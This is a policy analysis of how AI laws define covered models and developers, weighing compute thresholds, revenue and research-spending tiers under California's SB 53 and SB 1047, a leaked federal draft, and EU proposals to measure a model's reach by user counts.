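A developer can also train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta used a version of distillation to train its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a much larger one, Behemoth. Developers use the method mostly for commercial reasons, since smaller models are faster and cheaper to run.

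Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to have the teacher produce material for the student, and to train the student. If training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the teacher and 4 × 10^25 for the student, a rule that counts only the student's training covers about 7% of the compute used to train the two models. The EU's rules also count some of the compute used to produce the teacher's material, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

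Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would be awkward. A company that used one large teacher for ten students would have ten models over the threshold, including a tiny one trained only to sort emails. The student's developer may also not know how much compute the teacher's training used. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote, and Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took around 25% as much compute as its pretraining. A developer can estimate the compute used to generate such text, but another company's training records are normally secret.

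The gap matters more when the student's developer has never trained a large model than when one company trains both teacher and student, because in the latter case the teacher alone can bring the company under the law.

Other uses of compute are even harder to count. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, used models to generate practice environments with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Developers also train separate reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers partly credited such reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

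A developer who wanted to stay below a threshold would have reason to use all these methods. But most developers use them anyway to save money, so a regulator could rarely tell from the choice of method whether a developer was trying to avoid the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that thresholds are hard to game because a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, but this is true only when the training methods stay the same.

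### Counting the compute spent on answers

A model also uses compute each time it answers, and using more can improve the result. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and a user can ask for several attempts and keep the best. Tools can also make a model more capable. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude model a much stronger programmer by connecting it to outside tools and databases. None of this changes the model's training compute, so the same weights can have quite different abilities depending on how much compute the user applies to each task and what software surrounds the model.

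Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that compute thresholds ignore the compute a model uses to answer questions. It's hard to find a workable way to add this compute to the total.

If a law also counted the compute used to produce a single answer, a model's total would hardly change, even if long reasoning made the answer far better. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it processes. Reasoning through a million tokens on one hard problem would therefore take about 2 × 10^17 operations, which is one part in 500 million of a 10^26 threshold.

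Suppose instead that the law counted the compute used to answer all users. If the same model handled a trillion tokens a day, it would use 2 × 10^23 operations daily and pass 10^26 in 500 days without any further training. A popular assistant that mostly rewrites emails would cross the threshold, while a stronger model with a few hundred specialist users would not. The threshold would in effect measure use, and the developer would find out only after release whether the model had crossed it. The developer of an open-weight model might never find out, because other people run the model on their own machines.

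A more refined approach would convert answering time into an equivalent amount of training. Regulators would ask how much more training a model would need to do as well when answering quickly as it now does when answering slowly. But the conversion rate depends on the task. Extra time helps a good deal with a proof, where the model can check its own steps, and very little with recalling an obscure date. To find the rate for a dangerous skill, someone would have to test the model on that skill at several answering times. Those tests would already measure the skill directly, so the regulator would not need the conversion.

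The compute a model uses when answering is more useful as a condition of testing. A rule can require evaluators to give the model as much time and as many tools as a determined user could provide.

### Images and biology

Even when training methods are the same, FLOP totals are a poor way to compare different kinds of model. The image generator that the Commission gives as an example took about 10^23 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the American threshold. An image model of that size may not help anyone plan a cyberattack, but it may be enough to produce fake sexual images of a classmate. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is irrelevant to that harm.

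Biological models are a more serious problem for compute thresholds, because they may be relevant to catastrophic risks but use much less compute than leading language models. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. The standard formula puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 22 times the biology threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110 but less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

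Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, to reduce the risk of misuse. Training could have used the same amount of compute with those genomes included. For specialised models like this, a regulator may learn more from the contents of the training data than from the number of operations.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Until December 2026, the argument that frontier models could fall below 10^26 FLOP rested largely on trends and outside estimates, since the leading labs keep their compute totals secret. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Some of the models below 10^26 advanced the frontier,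 he wrote. He added that public estimates had typically been too high and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability.

His colleague Sam McCandlish published the same figure that day. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning too, so if the figure had covered pretraining alone, some of the models might still have been over the threshold.

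Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov had previously guessed that the company's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26, and after the disclosure he worked with a figure four times lower. Compute is hard for outsiders to estimate partly because chips perform more operations per second on less precise numbers, so anyone working from hardware has to guess which number format the developer used. A fourfold error can easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Nesov's downward revision also suggests that existing forecasts of how many models will pass 10^26, which depend partly on outside estimates, may be too high.

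How a rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP treats a capable model below that line depends on whether a duty attaches to the model or the developer. Under SB 53, anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above the threshold is a frontier developer. One sufficiently large run is therefore enough to bring Anthropic under the law, and Anthropic's duty to publish a risk framework continues even if its next model is smaller. Other duties apply to particular models. For example, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would not require one, however capable it was.

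A competitor that reached the same level of capability without ever starting a run above 10^26 would not be a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Anthropic's disclosure does not establish that such a company exists. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he says he cannot see their figures. But if efficiency improves sixfold each year, a company could match that 6 × 10^25 model a year later with only 10^25.

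McCandlish argued that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute can miss capable models when used alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that relying on this threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

### The dispute over a federal threshold of 10^25

Anthropic had been asking for a lower threshold since June. McCandlish said it had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. It now wants 10^25 for large developers, but expects this change to affect it more than most of its competitors because its efficient training keeps many of its models between the two figures. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much they speed up AI research, as well as the size of individual training runs.

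In October, a draft federal bill with that threshold leaked. The 37-page text never names Anthropic, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirmed that it was a translation of the company's proposals into legislative language, which Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. His statement appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

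The draft bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modification". As in California, anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A second tier has a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Across the two tiers, the bill would require safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluations every 180 days, and it would let a federal court suspend a dangerous model for an initial 45 days. It would also bar states from imposing their own rules on several of these matters.

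David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticized the threshold. In a post partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that large labs could absorb the fixed costs of compliance much more easily than small ones.

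Kaplan's disclosure four days later undermined part of this. Some of Anthropic's frontier models used less than a tenth of 10^27, though that figure may fit the industry's largest training runs. A threshold well above 10^25 would exclude models that Sacks would presumably call frontier.

His worry about startups is better founded. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP is within the means of a well-funded startup, and computing keeps getting cheaper. "Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, since most startups build on other companies' models and never train a large one. But the draft's definition alone leaves unclear how to treat a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model whose original training exceeded 10^25 FLOP. If the earlier compute counts towards the startup's total, even a small modification could make it a frontier developer. California's vetoed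 SB 1047 avoided this problem with a separate threshold for fine-tuning.

McCandlish's version of the proposal would answer much of Sacks's objection because it applies the lower threshold only to large developers. The leaked draft follows it only in part, since its first tier has no revenue test. The burden on a startup would depend on that tier's duties. A short report on each new model would be a nuisance, but paying outside evaluators twice a year could be a serious expense.

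The two sides also differ over what "less capable" means. Sacks compares a model trained with 10^25 FLOP to the current leading models, and by that standard it will always look modest. Anthropic's argument is about absolute ability. If efficiency improves as quickly as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that a startup trains with 10^25 FLOP in late 2027 could match one trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026, which may well be frontier level. Congress could decide that the danger at that level was tolerable, but it would need evidence about what the models can do, which compute totals don't provide.

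Safety advocates had the opposite objection, that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. By 20 October, Anthropic had promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino said the company would clarify the provisions on state law and was open to discussing how much the government should have to prove in court.

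### Critics and defenders

Much of this confirms objections that researchers raised early. Writing for Stanford's foundation model centre in 2023, Bommasani did not accept success on the training objective as a guide to the capabilities that matter to society. GPT-4o and o3 illustrate why, since they have about the same pretraining loss but very different abilities. He also doubted that compute predicts risk, which is harder to test because there is no agreed measure of risk.

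In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker gives as one example Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model from 2023 that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year. By the standard formula for estimating training compute, the smaller model used about a fifth as much. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, also criticised compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. He and Ketan Ramakrishnan later argued for regulating companies instead of models.

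Defenders of compute thresholds can concede nearly all of this, since Heim and Koessler want compute only as a first filter. Epoch AI lists what the compute totals leave out but still considers them useful, partly because regulators can compare them across companies. It also expects the developers that spend the most on compute to keep producing the most advanced capabilities. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

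The best remaining argument for compute thresholds is cost. A university group that trains a model with 10^22 FLOP can show in a few minutes that it is a thousand times below the EU's threshold. If the law relied on capability tests alone, the group would have to find evaluators and pay for tests in biology and hacking to prove that it was exempt. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed as a shared measure of progress, would reflect better pretraining algorithms, but it too misses gains from reinforcement learning.

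That argument supports compute as a simple way to exempt developers who are nowhere near the frontier. It is much weaker for models between 10^25 and 10^26, where Anthropic's disclosure places at least some frontier models. In that range, leaving a dangerous model unexamined is a worse mistake than burdening a harmless developer with paperwork and testing, which favours the lower threshold if the initial duties are light. The EU has some protection against setting the threshold too high, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below 10^25 but is just as capable as those above it. SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute alone, so a Californian regulator who discovered a similarly capable model below the threshold would have to wait for the legislature to change the number.

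## Company size: revenue, training cost and research spending

A legislature that wants a low compute threshold but doesn't want to burden startups can add a test of the developer's size. American bills and proposals have mostly measured size by revenue, training cost or research spending. Revenue is what a developer earns from customers in a year. Training cost is what it spends on computing for one model. Research spending is everything it spends on developing AI in a year, including salaries, failed experiments and models it never releases.

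Revenue mainly indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but only roughly, because a developer with $600 million in sales may still be losing money. Training cost is a proxy for capability because it is essentially compute multiplied by a price. Research spending comes closest to measuring whether a company is at the frontier, because one that spends billions a year on general-purpose AI is presumably trying to build the most advanced models.

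Revenue is easier to check than training cost or research spending, since accountants and tax authorities already check it. The other two require someone to decide which expenses belong to which project.

Financial thresholds are common in other fields of American law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the Fair Labor Standards Act, which exempts many businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from keeping certain records, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which singles out banks with at least $250 billion in assets. The Dodd-Frank threshold targets banks whose failure would cause widespread harm. Revenue thresholds in AI laws mostly serve the same purpose as the labour law's, which is to protect firms that would struggle with the paperwork.

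### SB 1047 and the cost of a training run

California's vetoed SB 1047 combined a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost condition of $100 million. Legislators added the cost condition because critics expected prices to fall until many ordinary companies could afford to train models above the compute threshold.

Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million. At that rate, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cost condition would have determined which models were covered. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, $100 million buys 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP after two years and 5.7 × 10^26 after four. A fixed cost threshold is then equivalent to a compute threshold that rises about 1.4-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, so the law would still have covered more models over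 time, though fewer than a fixed compute threshold would have.

A training-cost threshold would also have stopped covering dangerous capabilities sooner than a compute threshold. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year and compute becomes 1.4 times cheaper, a capability that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $12 million in a year.

Training cost also depends on how a developer gets its chips. A developer that owns them, or gets a discount from a cloud company that has invested in it, may record a lower cost than a competitor that rents the same chips. A law can require every developer to use a standard market price, but the resulting figure is then an indirect measure of compute. The California report describes monetary cost as hard to compare across developers for similar reasons.

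SB 1047 made better use of training cost in its fines. According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*, a developer could have been fined up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first offence and up to 30% for a repeat. For a model with a compute cost of $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. Because the maximum is proportional to cost, a small difference in cost changes it only slightly.

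### Two tiers in SB 53

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, drops training cost and uses revenue instead. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the law aims to cover the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies. A frontier developer, meaning anyone who has begun a training run of more than 10^26 operations, becomes a "large frontier developer" if its gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table is based on the statute as reprinted in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

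| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new or substantially modified frontier model it deploys | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No extra duty |
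| Risk framework | None | Write it, publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from the developer's own use of its models | None | Send the state summaries of any assessments, normally every three months |
| Public statements | No materially false claims about catastrophic risk | Also none about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff, who must receive notice of their rights | Also an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who complained |
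| State fines | None in the law itself | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row shows a weakness in the lower tier. A smaller developer that hides a serious incident breaks the law, but the section on civil penalties names only large frontier developers. Unless the attorney general can use another statute, there may be no fine. The whistleblower rules are an exception, since an employee can sue a developer of either size and recover legal fees.

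The revenue figure includes the revenue of the developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A ten-person laboratory inside a large conglomerate therefore counts as large if it trains a big enough model. A startup does not count as large merely because a rich investor holds a minority stake without control.

Few companies meet both conditions. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of actors the law covers at "only a handful".

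### From $100 million to $500 million

In early July 2025, SB 53 had no revenue test. A draft of its findings asserted that a threshold of 10^26 operations "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars", which would have made a revenue test unnecessary. But Heim and Koessler estimated that this much computing would cost far less, and the price was falling.

That month the bill's author agreed to add a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid overburdening startups. The figure came from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published on 7 July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee's amendments also removed the claim about highly resourced developers.

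By September, the threshold had risen to $500 million. The California State Assembly listed this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with removing independent audits that would have started in 2030. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.

The round of amendments that raised the revenue threshold fivefold also created the lower tier, so it was only a partial retreat. Under the July version, a company with $50 million in revenue had no duties however large its model was, but under the final law it has to report incidents and publish basic facts. Companies with between $100 million and $500 million in revenue gained the most, because the final law exempts them from the risk framework and the audits.

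Neither figure was based on an estimate of compliance costs. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic said smaller companies are "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The concern about burdens is reasonable, but the claim about powerful models is weaker now that a capable model no longer requires the largest budget. Anthropic itself has trained frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

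Other states have copied California's definition. New York's RAISE Act originally combined a similar compute threshold with a compute cost of $100 million and also covered distilled models. The legislature replaced both provisions with California's language in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, also match California's definition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) endorses mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

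With a shared definition, companies need to work out only once whether these laws cover them, but the laws in all three states now exclude the same developers. New York's original text would have partly covered small models distilled from large ones.

### Regulating the company

SB 53 classifies developers first by compute and then by revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would start with the company instead. In their illustrative wording, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on broad, general-purpose models would count. They are flexible about the figure and say a legislature could count only spending on compute.

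Much of their case rests on the weaknesses of compute thresholds, but they also point to risks that don't come from any one model. A developer might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful model. It might hire a saboteur or quietly abolish an internal safety body. It might also have two models, a highly capable autonomous agent without knowledge of dangerous biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge. An evaluator who tested each model alone could miss what the two can do together.

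Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, partly because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. They supervise banks as institutions because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a sound product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, since developers must keep watching for new attacks on the systems they run. The comparison with banks works well for a model on the developer's own servers, but an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded seems more like a drug.

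Regulating the company would also avoid arguments over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to new software. SB 53 requires a new report when a modification is "substantial", and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could instead report at regular intervals on all the systems they are building or running, and again before any decision likely to produce a large gain in capability or a serious new risk.

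Their research-spending trigger is harder to apply than they suggest. They criticise compute thresholds for leaving it unclear whether failed training runs and synthetic data count, but research spending raises similar questions. A developer may use the same chips to serve customers during the day and train models at night, and the same engineers may work on both the product and the next model. Private companies don't usually publish a breakdown of these costs, so outsiders would struggle to check a developer's claim to be below the threshold.

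Ball and Ramakrishnan's best reply is that few companies would be close to the threshold. They estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers. With so few companies to watch, a regulator could tolerate rough accounting and would probably notice if one of them split its research budget among several subsidiaries. Corporate, labour and banking law already give courts ways to treat related companies as one.

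SB 53 partly resembles a compromise that has been called a sensible intermediate step, in which a large training run brings a developer under the law and the duties then cover its wider conduct. A large developer's framework must describe its internal governance and how it protects unreleased weights. But the framework applies to the developer's frontier models, so the theft of a training method would fall outside it.

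### Small developers and large outsiders

The California report, published a few weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, makes the same two objections as Bommasani to generic measures of company size. They can miss a small developer, such as China's DeepSeek, that has an influential model, and they can cover a very large company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

Four invented developers show how far the different money tests avoid these mistakes. The training costs use Heim and Koessler's price.

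| Developer | Revenue above $500 million | SB 1047's compute and cost tests | SB 53 | AI research spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company: $10 billion revenue, $8 billion research, model of 10^27 FLOP ($700 million) | Yes | Yes | Upper tier | Yes |
| Retail chain: $50 billion revenue, $200 million research, model of 10^24 FLOP ($0.7 million) | Yes | No | No | No |
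| Well-funded laboratory: $40 million revenue, $1.2 billion research, model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP ($210 million) | No | Yes | Lower tier | Yes |
| Efficient startup: $60 million revenue, $150 million research, model of 6 × 10^25 FLOP ($42 million) | No | No | No | No |

A threshold based on revenue alone would wrongly include a high-revenue retailer with an unremarkable model and wrongly exclude a low-revenue laboratory. SB 53 excludes the retailer because it also requires a large training run, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger excludes it by counting only spending on general-purpose AI. The California report objected to "customary" business measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, so its objection has less force against a measure designed for that industry.

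None of these tests covers the startup, even if its model is as capable as the laboratory's. Adding a revenue test to a compute threshold can't help, because the law would then cover only developers that meet both conditions. Tests based on spending won't reliably cover developers that build capable models for less money.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit to having no very good answer for the rest. They argue that the leading companies will still encounter some new risks first, and that governments need to learn about them. This is a strong argument for making the largest developers disclose more, but it does little to justify letting a smaller developer leave an equally dangerous model unprotected against theft.

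### The step at $500 million

Any threshold treats nearly identical developers on either side of it differently. Suppose two companies have equally capable frontier models and revenues of $499 million and $501 million. Under SB 53, only the second must write a risk framework and publish summaries of its assessments, and it faces fines of up to $1 million. The law doesn't phase these duties in as revenue rises, although the first company still has some duties under the lower tier.

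If the full set of duties cost $5 million a year in staff, lawyers and evaluations, it would take 1% of revenue from a company at the $500 million threshold but 10% from one with $50 million. This is why a legislature might exempt small developers from duties with high fixed costs. It also suggests that the added expense would be fairly small, relative to revenue, for companies that cross the threshold.

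A steep increase in legal duties at a size threshold can affect firm size. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, such as the requirement to set up a works council. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that firms bunched just below 50 employees and that their number dropped sharply at the threshold.

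They then modelled the size French firms would have reached without the rules. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, given how slowly French wages adjust, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The bunching is visible in the data, but the GDP estimates depend on the model's assumptions.

The French finding is a fair warning for AI laws, but its estimates don't apply to them. A French firm could stay under the limit by not hiring one more person. An AI developer with $480 million in revenue that expected to double its sales would have to turn away about $460 million to stay under California's $500 million limit. No sensible company would give up that much revenue to avoid writing a risk framework. The French estimates also come from an economy with many firms near the limit, while only a few AI developers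 are likely to be near $500 million in any year.

Developers are more likely to bunch just below the compute threshold, because one planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could shorten it by a tenth without making the model much less capable. The developer would then avoid both tiers of SB 53, provided it had never started a run above the threshold. A company close to a research spending threshold could delay an order for chips until January.

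A developer may also be able to lower its reported revenue through its contracts. If an independent cloud company sells $2 billion of access to a laboratory's model and pays the laboratory a fifth, the laboratory could report $400 million and remain in the lower tier. The affiliate rule would not add the cloud company's revenue to the laboratory's, because neither company controls the other. SB 53 doesn't define gross revenue, so the result would depend largely on which company the accounting rules treat as the seller.

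Basing the tiers on last year's revenue gives developers some certainty, since they know in January whether they are in the upper tier. But a company that grows from $100 million to $3 billion in revenue during 2027 stays in the lower tier until January 2028. A company whose revenue falls from $600 million to $450 million leaves the upper tier the following January, even though it still has the same models and may be cutting safety staff to save money. Averaging revenue over several years would keep the shrinking company covered for longer, but it would also delay coverage of the growing one.

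### A rich laboratory with few customers

The well-funded laboratory in the table is the hardest case for a revenue test. Suppose it has raised $3 billion from investors, none of whom controls it. Investment isn't revenue, so California counts only the $40 million it earns from customers. The laboratory could easily afford to write a risk framework, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

The laboratory becomes a frontier developer when it starts its training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. From then on it must protect whistleblowers, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. If it sells access to the finished model, it must publish the basic report. It doesn't have to say whether it assessed the model for catastrophic risk or what it found.

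If the laboratory keeps the model for its own research, it doesn't have to publish even that report, which is due only when a developer deploys a model. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and access given mainly for evaluation doesn't count. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use, but this laboratory is exempt. It could therefore use a frontier model to automate its research for a year, and the state might learn nothing about it unless something went wrong.

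The legislature knew it was leaving this kind of gap, and acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. But the laboratory in this example is small only in its sales. It spends $1.2 billion a year on research, so it would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, and it would also meet SB 1047's training-cost test.

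California can reconsider whom it counts as a "large frontier developer" in the first annual review of SB 53's definitions, due by 1 January 2027. One aim of the review is to make sure the term describes "well-resourced frontier developers". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, includes which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape the state's oversight for years.

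One possible change is to place a frontier developer in the upper tier if either its revenue or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $500 million. This would cover the laboratory without affecting the retailer or a startup with a modest budget. The state would have to define research spending, which would raise accounting problems, but the definition would apply only to developers that had already passed the compute threshold, and any of them near the $500 million line could afford the paperwork.

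## Reach: numbers of users and dependent applications

Reach measures how widely people use a model, and it can be counted in users, business customers, queries or applications that depend on the model. A legislature that cares about use can try to count it directly instead of relying on revenue, which is a poor guide because a developer can give away a chatbot or publish weights that earn it nothing.

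### How faults multiply with use

The basic argument for heavier duties on popular models is that a rare fault can harm more people when a model has more users. A chatbot might make one serious mistake, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine, for every ten million people who use it for a week. At that rate, it would average about five such mistakes a year with one million weekly users and 5,200 with one billion.

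A safety measure therefore does more good on a popular model. If extra testing costs $5 million a year and prevents half of these mistakes, the developer with one million users pays about $1.9 million for each mistake prevented, while the developer with one billion users pays about $1,900.

A thousand equally faulty models with a million users each would together also make 100 mistakes a week, so concentrating users on one model doesn't cause the mistakes. The advantage of regulating the single large model is that one developer can fix the fault for everybody at once.

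Concentration creates a separate danger because many products can fail together. If 1,000 products each run on a different model, and each model fails on a random 1% of days, about ten products fail on a typical day. A day with 30 failures is less than a one-in-a-million event. If all 1,000 run on one such model, they all fail on 1% of days and none fail on the others. The average number of failures is the same, but when the shared model fails, customers have no working product to switch to. Wrong judgements can also coincide. If every bank in a city uses the same model to assess loans, an applicant whom it misjudges at one bank will probably do no better at the others.

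The number of users is a weak indicator of this second danger. A model that schedules operations for every hospital in a region might have only a few thousand users. Counting dependent applications and noting what they do would reveal more.

### When one user is enough

The arithmetic changes when a single user could cause a catastrophe, for instance by using a model to help make a biological weapon. Let p be the chance that any one user does this, and n the number of users. If users act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

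1 − (1 − p)^n

| Users | p = 1 in 1 billion | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 million | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 billion | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

If each user independently has a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one will do so is about 10% with one million users, and a catastrophe is nearly certain with 100 million. But a model with only 10,000 users is just as dangerous as the one with a million if each user's chance is a hundred times higher. A small user base therefore gives little protection when a model is very capable or has poor safeguards.

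Legal duties that applied only once a model became popular could easily come too late. If each user had a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of one occurring would already be about 99% at 45 million users, the threshold the EU uses for online platforms. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a threshold of about 100,000 users.

Reach matters for catastrophic risk because it determines how good the safeguards have to be. To keep the overall chance of a catastrophe at 1%, a developer with one million users needs the chance per user to be no more than about one in 100 million. A developer with one billion users needs it to be a thousand times lower, or about one in 100 billion.

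Nobody knows the value of p, and it surely isn't the same for every user. People who want to do harm will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so an obscure model may attract more than its share of them. A developer can also lower p by vetting its customers. The public is much safer if a developer gives a dangerous biology model to 50 laboratories it has checked than if it sells the model to the first 50 people who ask.

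### The Joint Research Centre study

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), Röttger, Hovy and colleagues worked out how a regulator could measure reach. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

One definition of reach is the number of people who directly interact with a model by giving it input and getting a response. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and programmers whose software sends the model requests. It excludes people who read an article that a model wrote or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. If such indirect exposure counted, the measure would be useless, because almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

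Under their proposal, the companies that make a model available to users would report to the regulator every month. These companies include hosts and application builders as well as developers. For each model, a company would report up to three figures, counting only users in the EU:

- registered users who sent the model more than N requests through a website or app;
- for services that don't require registration, internet addresses that sent more than N requests;
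- customers who made more than N requests through a programming interface.

The regulator would then add up all companies' figures for each model. The study does not set a value for N, but suggests it should be above one, to exclude people who try a model once, and low enough to include casual users.

Programming interfaces are the main difficulty in counting users, because one customer may be an app with millions of users of its own. Röttger and colleagues therefore have the app's owner report its users too. If a model has three million users on its developer's chatbot and 2,000 customers on a cloud service, one of which is a language-learning app with four million users, the total is 7,002,000. This counts the app both as a customer and through its users, but one extra user in seven million is trivial. It also counts twice anyone who uses both the chatbot and the app. Röttger and colleagues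 expect double counting to be negligible overall, but this may be optimistic for a model used in many popular products.

Download counts and surveys are easier ways to measure a model's reach, but neither is adequate. Anyone can look up how often people have downloaded a model from Hugging Face, but that count doesn't show how many people used the model last month or how many of them live in the EU. Most people surveyed would know that they use ChatGPT, but not which version of which model answered them, so surveys can't reliably count the users of each model, which is what the AI Act regulates.

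Röttger and colleagues' proposal requires two user thresholds, but they don't give an exact figure for either. They suggest that companies should start reporting at some number of users in the thousands, and expect this to cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would become relevant to its legal status only at a much higher number, probably in the millions. Little public data exists for setting these thresholds, so they propose collecting reports for several months before basing any further duties on the thresholds.

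#### Which risks the study covers

Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. A popular model whose answers tend to oppose AI regulation could gradually shift public opinion, although each conversation has little effect. A model could also reinforce gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, spread American cultural norms or mislead people about climate change. These harms don't require a highly capable model or a malicious user. Röttger and colleagues argue that they are probably less severe than the catastrophes people fear from the most capable models, but are almost certainly happening already.

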